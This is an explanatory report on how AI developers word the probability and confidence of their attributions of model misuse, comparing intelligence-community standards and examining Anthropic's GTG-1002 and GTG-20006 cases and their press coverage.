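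Readers can misunderstand confidence levels even when a report prints numbers to explain them. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) asked people to read analysts' judgments about three overseas military operations, estimate the probabilities and say whether they would approve or delay each operation. The first two experiments had 275 and 796 participants. Participants understood the probability words better when they had a table of definitions or a range in the text. But they still misread the confidence levels, even when Duke widened or narrowed the printed range to match the analyst's confidence.

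Explaining the uncertainty in words worked better. In a third experiment, with 510 people, Duke told some of them where the analyst's uncertainty came from, and their decisions to approve an operation then matched the confidence level more closely. This suggests that "medium confidence, because we saw the firm's bids but no contract" would be more useful than "medium confidence" alone. However, the improvement in their decisions doesn't show that they had learned to distinguish between the two scales.

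Experience with the scales may help readers understand them. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed scientists who write for the IPCC (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022). The scientists gave wider ranges for statements made with "medium confidence" than for those made with "high confidence", as they should. But these scientists write such statements themselves, and in earlier interviews some IPCC authors said they considered the confidence and likelihood scales interchangeable.

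Even a careful reader could struggle to interpret "confidence", because the word covers several things. *Analytic Confidence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinions that reasonable people could hold about it, and how far new information might change the estimate. These can vary independently. One developer might have an undoubtedly genuine timesheet that its investigators interpret in three different ways. Another might have weak evidence but little hope of getting more.

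Some combinations of probability and confidence also make little sense. The National Intelligence University, which belongs to the US government, gives the example of saying that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and adding that this judgment has low confidence. It calls the statement nonsensical, and arithmetic mostly supports it. Today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates that new evidence might lead to. Suppose the estimate is 97% and there is a chance *q* that new evidence will cut it to 40%. Otherwise it can rise to 100% at most, so

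97 ≤ 40*q* + 100(1 − *q*)

and *q* can't exceed 3/60, or 5%. If the estimate is 70%, *q* can be as high as 30/60, or 50%. "Likely, with low confidence" can therefore be a sensible thing to write, but somebody who is almost certain can't also expect to change their mind.

Readers of threat reports face a more basic problem than the participants in these experiments did, because developers often give a confidence level without a probability word. Anthropic, for example, had medium confidence that the actor behind GTG-14022 was a contractor, but didn't say how probable this was. Readers can only guess the probability from the confidence level, so they may confuse the two scales even though the report gives only one.

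### Objections to numbers

Analysts often object that a number looks more exact than their evidence. An investigator who has a timesheet and a few logins can reasonably feel that "73%" is too precise. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) observed that vague language about probability is "both common and deliberate" in national security.

Investigators can give a range instead of a single number such as "73%". The formats that worked in the experiments used ranges, some of them 30 points wide. Budescu (2016) suggested to the IPCC that each word should have a default range, which report writers could narrow when the evidence allowed, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)". An investigator with poor evidence can honestly write "50–85%", which readers will understand better than "likely". Anyone who finds even that too precise has the same reason to object to "likely", which also implies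 that the probability lies within some range but doesn't state the limits.

Some of the resistance to numbers comes from habit. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* reports that in the 1970s the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency asked why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. In 1976 the agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but it later dropped the trial. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success with numbers between 2004 and 2011. Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts also resisted at first, particularly when asked to use percentages, which looked like the result of a calculation. The unit wrote "very unlikely (1/10)" instead, and people got used to it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment because the unit's own manager ran the trial and reported the result, but it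 shows that working analysts can use numbers for years.

Readers seem to object less to numerical probabilities than writers do. In Irwin and Mandel's experiments, most non-experts preferred numbers to words. The analysts were about equally split, although most agreed that numbers were more informative. Non-experts' preferences probably matter more for a public report.

Numerical estimates can confuse decision-makers, but they can also reveal disagreements that words would hide. In spring 2011, analysts and officials gave Barack Obama estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) reports that the figures ran from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and that the president said he found the discussion confusing and even misleading. The numbers did not cause the disagreement.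 If everyone had said "there's a good chance", the meeting might have felt clearer, but Obama might not have learned that some of his advisers thought bin Laden probably wasn't there. Investigators at a developer can discuss their disagreements before they publish, and then print a range that reflects any that remain.

Developers may also worry that admitting doubt will reduce readers' trust. According to the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit guide *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, recent research suggests that openness about uncertainty doesn't undermine trust in an analysis or in the analyst's professionalism. The guide also warns that decision-makers can react badly to uncertainty and lose confidence in the analysis. Both could be true, since a minister who wanted a definite answer may be annoyed with an analyst but still think the analyst is honest.

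Readers can doubt a claim without losing trust in the developer who made it. Suppose a developer says there is a 75% chance that Brightwater, the marketing firm in the earlier example, ran some accounts. A reader who would have fully believed an unqualified claim that Brightwater ran them now thinks the firm may well not have. That reader has understood the report and may trust the developer as much as before.

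If a developer prints both a word and a number, their order may matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for European food-safety scientists, describes an experiment on the phrase "unlikely (20% chance)". People who saw the word first tended to choose outcomes at the far end of the range or beyond it, as though "unlikely" meant that something wouldn't happen. When the phrase was "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about equally above and below the correct one. "Unlikely" may be a special case, but putting the number first takes no extra effort.

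### From forecasts to accusations

Most of these experiments used forecasts or statements about the climate, whereas a threat report mainly makes claims about who has already done something. There is some evidence that tense alone makes little difference. Several of the IPCC sentences were about the past, such as one on sea levels about 125,000 years ago, and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same word. But they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of tense, and a statement about ancient sea levels is not an accusation, unlike a claim that someone misused a model.

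Subject matter seems to affect how readers interpret these words more than tense does. Wintle and colleagues compared their average best estimate for "likely", 73%, with the 54% found in an earlier climate study by Budescu's team. The participants and official scales also differed, so the topic may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure can be assumed to apply to readers of threat reports.

Readers' existing beliefs also affect how they understand these words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of the research, mentions that people's interpretations may depend partly on how common they think an event is. Someone who believes that Russia is behind most hacking may take "likely Russian" to mean 90%, while someone who thinks American companies blame Russia too readily may take it to mean 50%. In the climate studies, people's beliefs about climate change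 affected how they read the words. Wintle's group found no link between political orientation and best estimates, but the statements they tested weren't chosen to divide people by party.

Questions about attribution could also draw more of the "50%" answers that may mean "I don't know". Mandel and Irwin cite earlier work in which people gave this answer more often about single events than about how often something happens in a group. Who ran a particular set of accounts is a question about a single event. The true answer is also already fixed, even if nobody knows it, so giving any probability may seem odd. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people often call a hypothesis "likely" or "doubtful" but seldom give it a number.

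The finding that numbers help readers seems the safest to apply to claims about who misused a model. It held for climate statements and intelligence forecasts, under three different official scales, and there is no obvious reason why readers would ignore a printed range because it is about a culprit. How much numbers would help is less certain, because readers may treat a company's decision to name somebody as a sign that it is surer than it says, and a number can't prevent that.

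### One hedged statement in the news

People in an experiment read the researchers' exact words, but most people hear about a threat report from journalists, who may change the wording. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its attribution of GTG-20006, a group that attacked Ukrainian and other European government targets, was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", a hacking group based in Russia. Even the original wording could mean either that Anthropic had independently reached the same conclusion as others, or only that it had seen nothing to contradict them.

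Internazionale (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026), The Next Web (*Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, 2026) and CyberScoop covered the case.

| Text | Connection to Russia |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, heading | "Russian espionage" |
| Anthropic, body | Methods and targets "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage"; attribution "consistent with public reporting" |
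| Internazionale, headline | "Russian" campaigns |
| Internazionale, body | Methods "consistent with" Midnight Blizzard, which "allegedly" describes what the group did |
| The Next Web, body | A Russian-speaking operator; Anthropic "attributed it in line with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard |
| CyberScoop, body | Actions "aligned with Russian state espionage, matching behaviors linked to Midnight Blizzard" |

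All three articles kept a qualifier in the body, so the journalists evidently noticed that Anthropic was hedging, but the meaning shifted. Anthropic had compared the group's methods with Russian state espionage in general, and its attribution with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard. Internazionale's article, a version of which also appeared in ThePrint, merged the two comparisons and compared the methods directly with Midnight Blizzard's. CyberScoop's "matching" is stronger than "consistent with", because many groups could have methods consistent with Midnight Blizzard's without matching them.

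"Allegedly" also casts doubt on the wrong claim. Anthropic had watched the group use its models to run these operations, so it had good evidence that they took place. Its claim about the group's identity was weaker. A reader of that sentence could easily doubt the phishing but believe the Russian connection.

Neither the headline nor Anthropic's own heading has a qualifier. The headline isn't exactly wrong, because it covers several cases and some of the others have firmer links to Russia.

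Press coverage similarly changed the wording of OpenAI's February report. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) begins with a request from "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement", which is OpenAI's wording, but the headline attributes the request to "Chinese influence operations". Readers can see from "OpenAI says" that the claim is OpenAI's, but not how sure OpenAI was about the person.

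A handful of articles can't show how often this happens, and qualifiers can be added as well as dropped. In November 2025, the summary of Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group". Ten months later, Anthropic called what seems to be the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The company may have become less sure, or a different person may have written the sentence. Without defined terms, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

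## What do intelligence standards ask of an attribution statement?

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They gave confidence levels without explaining them, and the estimate was badly wrong. Two years later, Congress passed a law requiring checks on whether intelligence reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The National Intelligence University traces the current American rules to that law.

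The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets out the rules in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. It issued the first version in 2007 and the current one in January 2015. It has made small amendments since, and the director reapproved the standards in June 2023, according to the US Intelligence Community's website. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but some security firms have borrowed from it.

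### Directive 203

Under the directive, analysts must be objective, timely and independent of politics, and must use all the relevant information available. They must also follow nine "tradecraft standards", six of which bear directly on attribution. Analysts have to:

- describe how good their sources are
- say how likely a major judgment is and how sound its basis is, and explain what makes it uncertain
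- separate information from assumptions and judgments, and say what follows if an important assumption is wrong
- assess plausible alternatives
- explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones
- make the most accurate judgment they can, without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong

Anthropic would have had to write some of its cases differently to meet these standards. An analyst bound by the directive would have had to explain why Anthropic first attributed an operation to a "Chinese state-sponsored group" and, ten months later, apparently called the same operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". In the Central African case, the analyst would also have said which parts of the conclusion would still hold if Russia's foreign intelligence service did not control Politology.

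ODNI gives analysts two sets of terms for seven probability ranges and strongly encourages them not to mix the sets. Britain's scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts. NATO's scale has five steps. The version below comes from *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, guidance on cyber threat intelligence (CTI) from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams. FIRST gives percentages only for the middle three terms, but these imply the ranges for the other two.

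| Directive 203 | UK yardstick (approximate) | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to 5% | |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
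| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: above 90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | |

A developer that says it follows "intelligence standards" has not told readers what its words mean, because the American, British and NATO standards define them differently. A claim that an investigator puts at 42% would be "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and an "even chance" on NATO's. A claim at 85% would be "very likely" on the American scale, "highly likely" on the British one and "likely" on NATO's. The British range for "highly likely" ends at about 90%, where NATO's begins.

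The British scale has gaps between its ranges and no term for an exactly even chance, which is awkward for an investigator who can't choose between two suspects. But PHIA applies the scale to whether a statement is true or an event has already occurred, which suits attribution well. ODNI instead describes the likelihood of "an event or development", which sounds more like a forecast.

ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the ministry is likely responsible" would break this rule. The sentence could mean that the analyst has excellent grounds for an estimate of about 70%, or that the analyst is very sure the ministry did it. Senior officials had complained about such statements, and in 2013 an ODNI deputy director, Robert Cardillo, told some analysts to separate the two. ODNI added the rule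 to the directive in 2015.

### What counts as high confidence

The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. ODNI says only that confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind a judgment and on the analysts' understanding of the topic.

ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes its 2018 *Guide to Cyber Attribution* as a set of best practices and a "simple rubric" for attributing cyber operations when evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of major cyberattacks, sets out what appears to be the same rubric. Under it, investigators should consider why the attacker chose a particular victim and use outside sources such as security firms' reports and news coverage. They should also test their hypotheses against several sources and consider competing theories.

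The security company Sophos adapted its definitions from a scale that ODNI published and explains them in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*.

| Level | Congressional Research Service | Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| High | Beyond a reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative | Sound argument and consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources; few gaps or assumptions; low potential for deception |
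| Moderate | Clear and convincing evidence, but alternatives are possible | Credible and plausible information, without the quality or corroboration for a higher level |
| Low | Evidence points to an actor, but there are significant gaps | Doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information, or questionable sources |

The definitions in the middle column borrow from the law. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is mostly about how likely the claim is to be true, which an analyst following Directive 203 would express with a probability word. Sophos's definitions are mostly about the evidence. Investigators using Sophos's definition could have high confidence that there is a 60% chance a firm was responsible, but the middle column's definition would rule that out, because a 40% chance that somebody else did it is a reasonable doubt.

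"No viable alternative" is also a very strict test for an AI developer. In most cases where a developer suspects that a state directed the misuse, a contractor working on its own initiative is a viable alternative explanation, so the developer could rarely claim high confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence after assessing the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then state what remains uncertain, how this affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what could increase their confidence. This explanation is probably more useful to readers than the rating, since people in experiments often misread confidence levels given on their own.

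### What security firms do with the rules

FIRST recommends NATO's terms for both probability and confidence, and lets security teams use them in three ways. A team can give both measures in separate sentences, only a probability word, or only a confidence level. FIRST calls the last option the least complex, and gives the example "we assess with moderate confidence" that a named actor was responsible. This follows the ban on mixing the two scales, but only because it leaves out the probability.

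FIRST also gives criteria for choosing a probability word, and some are confusing. It calls an event "unlikely" if the evidence for it is limited or weak. But an investigator who has weak evidence for each of two equally common kinds of actor should put both near 50%. Weak evidence is a reason for low confidence, but it makes a claim unlikely only if the claim was unlikely to begin with or the evidence against it is stronger.

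Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has rules about when to name an actor as well as how to describe its certainty. Its analysts go through three stages:

1. **Activity cluster.** They usually need at least two related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file, and must explain why they grouped them.
2. **Temporary threat group.** They must be confident that a single actor is involved, and normally observe the activity for at least six months first.
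3. **Named threat actor.** They need high confidence, strong evidence from multiple reliable sources, and several pieces of information about each of the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

At Unit 42, a small review board drawn from several research teams checks the findings before a cluster or group moves up a stage. Whenever Unit 42 publicly links activity to a named actor, it must also state how confident it is.

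Unit 42 grades its evidence with the Admiralty System, which rates the reliability of a source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6. It initially gives its own monitoring data an A for reliability and an internet address a 4 for credibility ("doubtfully true"), because many unrelated services can share one address. Separate grades would suit chat logs well, because a developer's log reliably records what a user typed, but what the user typed may be false. When the Russian drone developers said that the Ministry of Defence funded them, the log would get an A for reliability and the claim perhaps a 3 for credibility ("possibly true").

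Unit 42 is less careful with its labels than with its stages of attribution. Its analysts can call a cluster "CL-STA-0001", where STA means state-sponsored, without high confidence in who is behind it. Anthropic's case numbers have the same problem.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, follows FIRST's guidance but is stricter about sources. It uses only information rated 1 or 2 from sources rated A or B, so it would leave out the drone developers' claim. It also links activity only to known hacking groups, and leaves any accusation against a state or an organisation to political decision-makers. This makes sense for a body that serves EU institutions, but an AI developer that followed the same rule would have to ignore some of its best evidence, because timesheets and internal reports often identify an employer and seldom a known hacking group.

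### Do the standards work?

The most basic criticism of confidence levels is that they combine several things in one rating. Friedman and Zeckhauser, who split confidence into three parts, give the example of a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, was virtually certain that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. But the CIA had found no reprocessing facility and no sign of work on a weapon, so he reported this judgment to President George W. Bush with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat.

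The National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to express near-certainty with low confidence. That is right if low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the estimate, but the combination makes sense if it means that the estimate depends mostly on background beliefs, which seems to be what Hayden meant. A developer could be in the same position if, for example, its investigators were 90% sure that a cluster works for Norland's government because nearly everyone who targets Norland's exiles does, even though nothing in the accounts indicates who it works for. Publishing an accusation on that basis would be like convicting someone on a stereotype, so readers need to know when a high probability comes mainly from background beliefs.

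Friedman and Zeckhauser also object to rating confidence by the number of sources, since one decisive source can be enough. This matters to AI developers, who often have only their own records. If they strictly applied Unit 42's requirement for multiple sources, they could not name a firm based on a genuine invoice alone. But someone can plant an invoice, and an independent source helps guard against that. For a public accusation, the stricter rule seems better, even if developers sometimes fail to name the firm responsible.

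The agencies also disagree about what confidence levels mean. The National Intelligence University found in 2019 that most agencies used the same three levels but had different criteria for them. All put the most weight on source quality, but some also considered assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The 2015 revision had not ended the confusion, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

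The boundaries of the probability ranges are partly arbitrary, as the differences between the American, British and NATO scales show. Some users also think there are too many ranges. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece by a former American analyst, proposes four categories instead of seven. The analyst, who had written and edited thousands of assessments, says only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework.

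The analyst also complains, incorrectly, that the directive makes people judge probabilities in steps of five percentage points. "Likely" and "unlikely" each cover 25 points, and only the ranges at the two ends are about five points wide. Those narrow ranges are useful for accusations, because a developer that needs to be 95% sure before it names a ministry needs different words for 80% and 97%.

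A developer could follow the standards, giving a probability, a confidence level and an alternative for every claim, and still name the wrong company. Each year ODNI evaluates hundreds of intelligence reports, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and interviews senior customers. From these reviews, it can tell whether analysts explained their sources and whether officials found the work useful. To learn how often claims called "likely" turn out to be true, somebody also has to compare the claims with what happened.

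Even people who are supposed to use terms for confidence and likelihood often don't. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that governments included a confidence level or a likelihood in only a few of their public attributions. The abstract of a 2023 hack.lu conference talk, *Why does the CTI industry struggle with communicating uncertainties?*, says that even reputable security firms can have trouble using these terms consistently within a single report. It suggests that people from technical jobs, where they worked with concrete facts, may find the terms abstract.

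There are still good arguments for the standards. PHIA argues that a yardstick makes analysts commit to a judgment, and prevents sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which only imply one. PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgments aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. Printing the yardstick's own ranges would avoid that problem.

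ODNI makes a similar argument about accuracy, noting that a clear judgment can be checked later. Nobody can show that "linked to the ministry" was wrong if any connection would make it true. Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments also give some reason to think that better confidence statements are possible. National security officials responded separately to each of the three aspects of confidence, and even novices could tell them apart when making forecasts. This suggests that the main problem is the single rating and that readers could handle more detail.

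### Rewriting the Midnight Blizzard attribution

Anthropic said its attribution of GTG-20006 was "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard. The table below rewrites that statement to show what the standards would change, following the British and American rules as far as the published facts allow. The last column marks everything invented for the example.

| Part | Rewritten statement | Origin |
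|---|---|---|
| Claim and probability | There is a 65–80% chance (likely) that GTG-20006 is part of Midnight Blizzard. | Range and word **invented**; Anthropic implies the claim but doesn't quite make it |
| Confidence level | We have moderate confidence in this estimate, because it rests mainly on methods and targets that another group could share. | Level and reason **invented** |
| Basis | One operator speaks Russian. The actor mainly targeted Ukrainian and other European government bodies, and drone manufacturers. It also attacked hotel guests through the companies that run hotel WiFi, a method that Microsoft described in July 2026. | Anthropic's report |
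| Main alternative | Most of the remaining 20–35% is the chance that a different Russian-speaking group has similar aims and copied some of the methods. | Alternative and figures **invented** |
| What would change the judgment | We would raise the estimate if we found a server that only Midnight Blizzard is known to use. We would lower it if the actor began using the hotel method only after Microsoft had described it. | Both tests **invented** |

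The date of the hotel attacks matters because anyone could have copied the method once Microsoft published it. Before then, a group using it would have had to invent it, learn it privately or find it in an earlier account. Anthropic's report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, but doesn't say when these attacks began or whether the "public reporting" it mentions includes Microsoft's report.

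Readers could dispute "moderate" even in this invented version. It fits Sophos's definition fairly well, but a 65% chance hardly amounts to "clear and convincing" evidence, so someone using the Congressional Research Service's definitions might call the confidence low. The reason given after the word shows readers what Anthropic would mean by it.

The rewrite also leaves out who gives the operators their orders. Anthropic's heading, "Russian espionage", suggests that they work for the Russian state, and that claim would need its own probability and basis.

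If Anthropic meant only that it had seen nothing to contradict the public reporting, it could have said so honestly in fewer words: "Others have linked this actor to Midnight Blizzard. We have not reached our own judgment." That would be a respectable statement to publish, and readers would not mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Which rules suit a public report?

Intelligence standards are written for readers who can ask questions. Bush could ask Hayden what was missing from the case about Syria, and the former analyst in The Cipher Brief says the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call. An official may also be able to read the evidence in a classified annex. Most readers of a threat report have only the text, and many see only the sentence a journalist quotes.

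A developer should therefore put the probability, with its range, in the sentence that names the actor. The confidence level can go in the next sentence, as ODNI's rule requires, but it needs a reason. FIRST's simplest option, a confidence level with no probability, is a poor choice for readers who can't ask what "moderate" means.

The developer should also state the main alternative to its attribution and what would change its mind, since a sceptical official would ask about those first. If its judgment has changed since an earlier report, it should say so and explain why, because few readers will compare the two reports.

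Some rules are useful even though the public never sees the work they require. The common standards from PHIA (2025) require British analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including contrary evidence. A developer that did this could answer a later complaint even if it had published little of its evidence. A review board like Unit 42's would also help, as long as some of its members had not worked on the case.

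Unit 42's six-month wait is harder to copy, because a developer usually wants to ban a harmful account at once and can't observe it afterward. But Unit 42 allows an earlier decision when it has an exceptional amount of good data, and months of chat logs might qualify.

Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* explains that the British military intelligence service already uses the yardstick's defined terms with the general public, in its social media posts about the war in Ukraine. Terms that fit in a post of a few sentences will also fit in a threat report.

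Writing a full statement like the one for GTG-20006 for every claim would be tedious in a report with dozens of cases. ODNI asks for a full explanation of uncertainty only for "major analytic judgments". For a developer, these would include any claim that names a person or an organisation or accuses a government. One sentence is usually enough for a claim that two accounts belong to the same cluster.

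## How much evidence should a public attribution disclose?

A developer can choose its probability words well and still give readers no way to check whether its attribution is right. Anthropic's best-known attribution led to a dispute about this. On 13 November 2025, the company announced that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. It assessed "with high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state.

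### The dispute over GTG-1002

The 13-page report that came with the announcement gives no basis for that assessment. Anthropic calls the group Chinese and state-sponsored in the opening summary, then spends nearly all of the report on how the attackers used Claude. It does cite the rate of requests as evidence for another claim, that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, so readers can weigh that one. The report leaves out the targets' names and all indicators of compromise.

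Security researchers complained almost at once that Anthropic's report disclosed too little. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on, because it had no indicators and existing tools already detect the techniques it described, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out", as quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). BleepingComputer had asked Anthropic for technical details and got no answer. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the report lacked even an "attribution hint".

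Mike Bell, the founder of a security firm, pointed out in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the finding. He was writing less than a day after publication, and said these gaps didn't mean the attribution was wrong.

China's government rejected the accusation without discussing the details. On 14 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that he was not familiar with the report, but criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes the claim in its headline as "refuted by China", although Lin offered no evidence to refute it.

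Anthropic then explained its attribution in interviews and testimony. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and seemed to stop during a Chinese holiday. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence pointing to China, and that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements.

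In December, Logan Graham, who leads an Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified before two US House subcommittees. In his written statement, which appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he listed similar evidence, including technical evidence from the network that the group used to hide its location, and added that the operators took lunch breaks. He called the group "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)-sponsored", although none of the evidence he listed distinguishes sponsorship by the party from sponsorship by the state.

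| Anthropic's evidence | Who else it might fit | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure overlaps with earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors | Another user of the same relay servers | The server addresses and the names of the earlier groups |
| Targets match the goals of Chinese intelligence | A contractor hoping to sell the data | The targets, or at least their countries and industries |
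| Office hours, lunch breaks and free weekends | Any office in the same time zone | A chart of activity by hour and day |
| A pause during a Chinese holiday | Any Chinese employer | The date |

Taken together, this is decent evidence that the operators worked in China. The evidence for state sponsorship rests mainly on the first two rows, where readers have the least information. Mandiant reported in 2024 that several Chinese espionage groups share relay networks, which contractors often run. An overlap with such a network could therefore point to Chinese espionage in general without identifying a particular group or its employer. Graham said that GTG-1002 controlled its own network, which would make an overlap more informative, but he didn't say what overlapped with what.

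The holiday is also hard to identify. According to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and spent the next ten days banning accounts, so the known attacks took place in September. But China had no ordinary public holiday in 2025 between the Dragon Boat Festival, which ended on 2 June, and National Day on 1 October. Anthropic may have been counting earlier preparations, or it may have meant 3 September, when Beijing held a military parade to mark Japan's defeat in 1945. There is probably a simple answer, but readers can't find it without a date, which Anthropic could have given with little downside.

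Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, so a group that chose a closely watched American one may have wanted people to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. But if the attackers did want attention, a false flag becomes a little more plausible, because somebody who wanted China to take the blame would also want Anthropic to notice. That person could easily keep Chinese office hours, but would find it harder to fake an overlap with servers that only Chinese groups use.

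Many people have repeated the attribution, but nobody seems to have publicly confirmed it with separate evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) repeats Anthropic's "high confidence". US Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director about the case, and eight of the nine footnotes in their letter cite Anthropic. At the hearing, no member of Congress asked Graham how Anthropic knew who the attackers were, or asked Royal Hansen, a Google security executive who also testified, whether Google's own records supported the attribution.

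Some repetitions of Anthropic's claims differ from its original report. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, describes the actor as "likely China nexus", which is weaker than Anthropic's original wording. Anthropic itself later used a weaker phrase, "suspected state-sponsored". Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a database of malware and hacking groups, gives the attribution without a qualifier and lists the campaign's length as 18 months, a figure that isn't in Anthropic's report. Lee, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, wrote of about 30 *US* targets, whereas Graham had described them as foreign governments and global companies. Someone who found the attribution in all these places could easily think that several organisations had checked it.

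### Indicators and attribution evidence

Evidence that helps companies detect an attack is different from evidence of who carried it out, but many critics treated the two as one. A specialist who writes under the name djnn wrote that threat reports normally contain details such as domains, file hashes and the addresses behind phishing emails, and complained that little in Anthropic's report was verifiable. A company could have used those details to search its network for signs of the same attackers, but it would not have learned who they were, because a file hash identifies a file and not the person who wrote it.

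Attribution evidence lets other people test a claim about who was responsible, though it may be useless for defence. For example, Klein's remark about office hours is relevant to where the operators worked, but security teams can't use it to decide whom to block.

An indicator becomes attribution evidence when somebody can connect it to an actor they already know. If Anthropic had published the addresses of GTG-1002's relay servers, a security firm might have recognised one from an earlier case. This is presumably why Anthropic's private recipients could have tested the attribution better than the public. If any of them tested it, they don't appear to have published the result.

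Beaumont's criticisms are also slightly inconsistent. If existing tools already detect everything the group did, defenders lost little when Anthropic withheld details of the tools the group used. They did lose the server addresses, which a company could have compared with its old logs to find out whether it had been a target. A month earlier, Volexity had published indicators for a Chinese-speaking group that used ChatGPT, so the use of an AI model is no reason to leave them out. But Volexity had that group's phishing emails and malware, while Anthropic mostly saw what the attackers did with Claude.

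Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures. This evidence would help readers check how much of the work Claude did, which is a separate question from who was using it.

Anthropic published indicators for several hacking cases in its September 2026 report, which partly answers Beaumont, but the indicators do much less to support the attributions. For GTG-20006, the group it connects to Midnight Blizzard, Anthropic provides indicators, the names of seven pieces of malware and a nickname that one operator used. Microsoft, which had already described the group's hotel WiFi method, could compare these details with its own records. Other readers have no obvious way to check the attribution, because Anthropic doesn't say which of the details, if any, connect GTG-20006 to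 Midnight Blizzard. Even a perfect match would identify the hacking group but not its employer.

The indicators in GTG-50014, the case about suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang, are more useful for identifying people. They include ID numbers for Telegram groups, and Anthropic also lists three aliases of a French-speaking operator. Investigators who follow criminal forums might recognise an alias, whereas an internet address may belong to a rented server that other customers have since used. But Anthropic doesn't explain why it suspected these people were affiliates of ShinyHunters rather than imitators.

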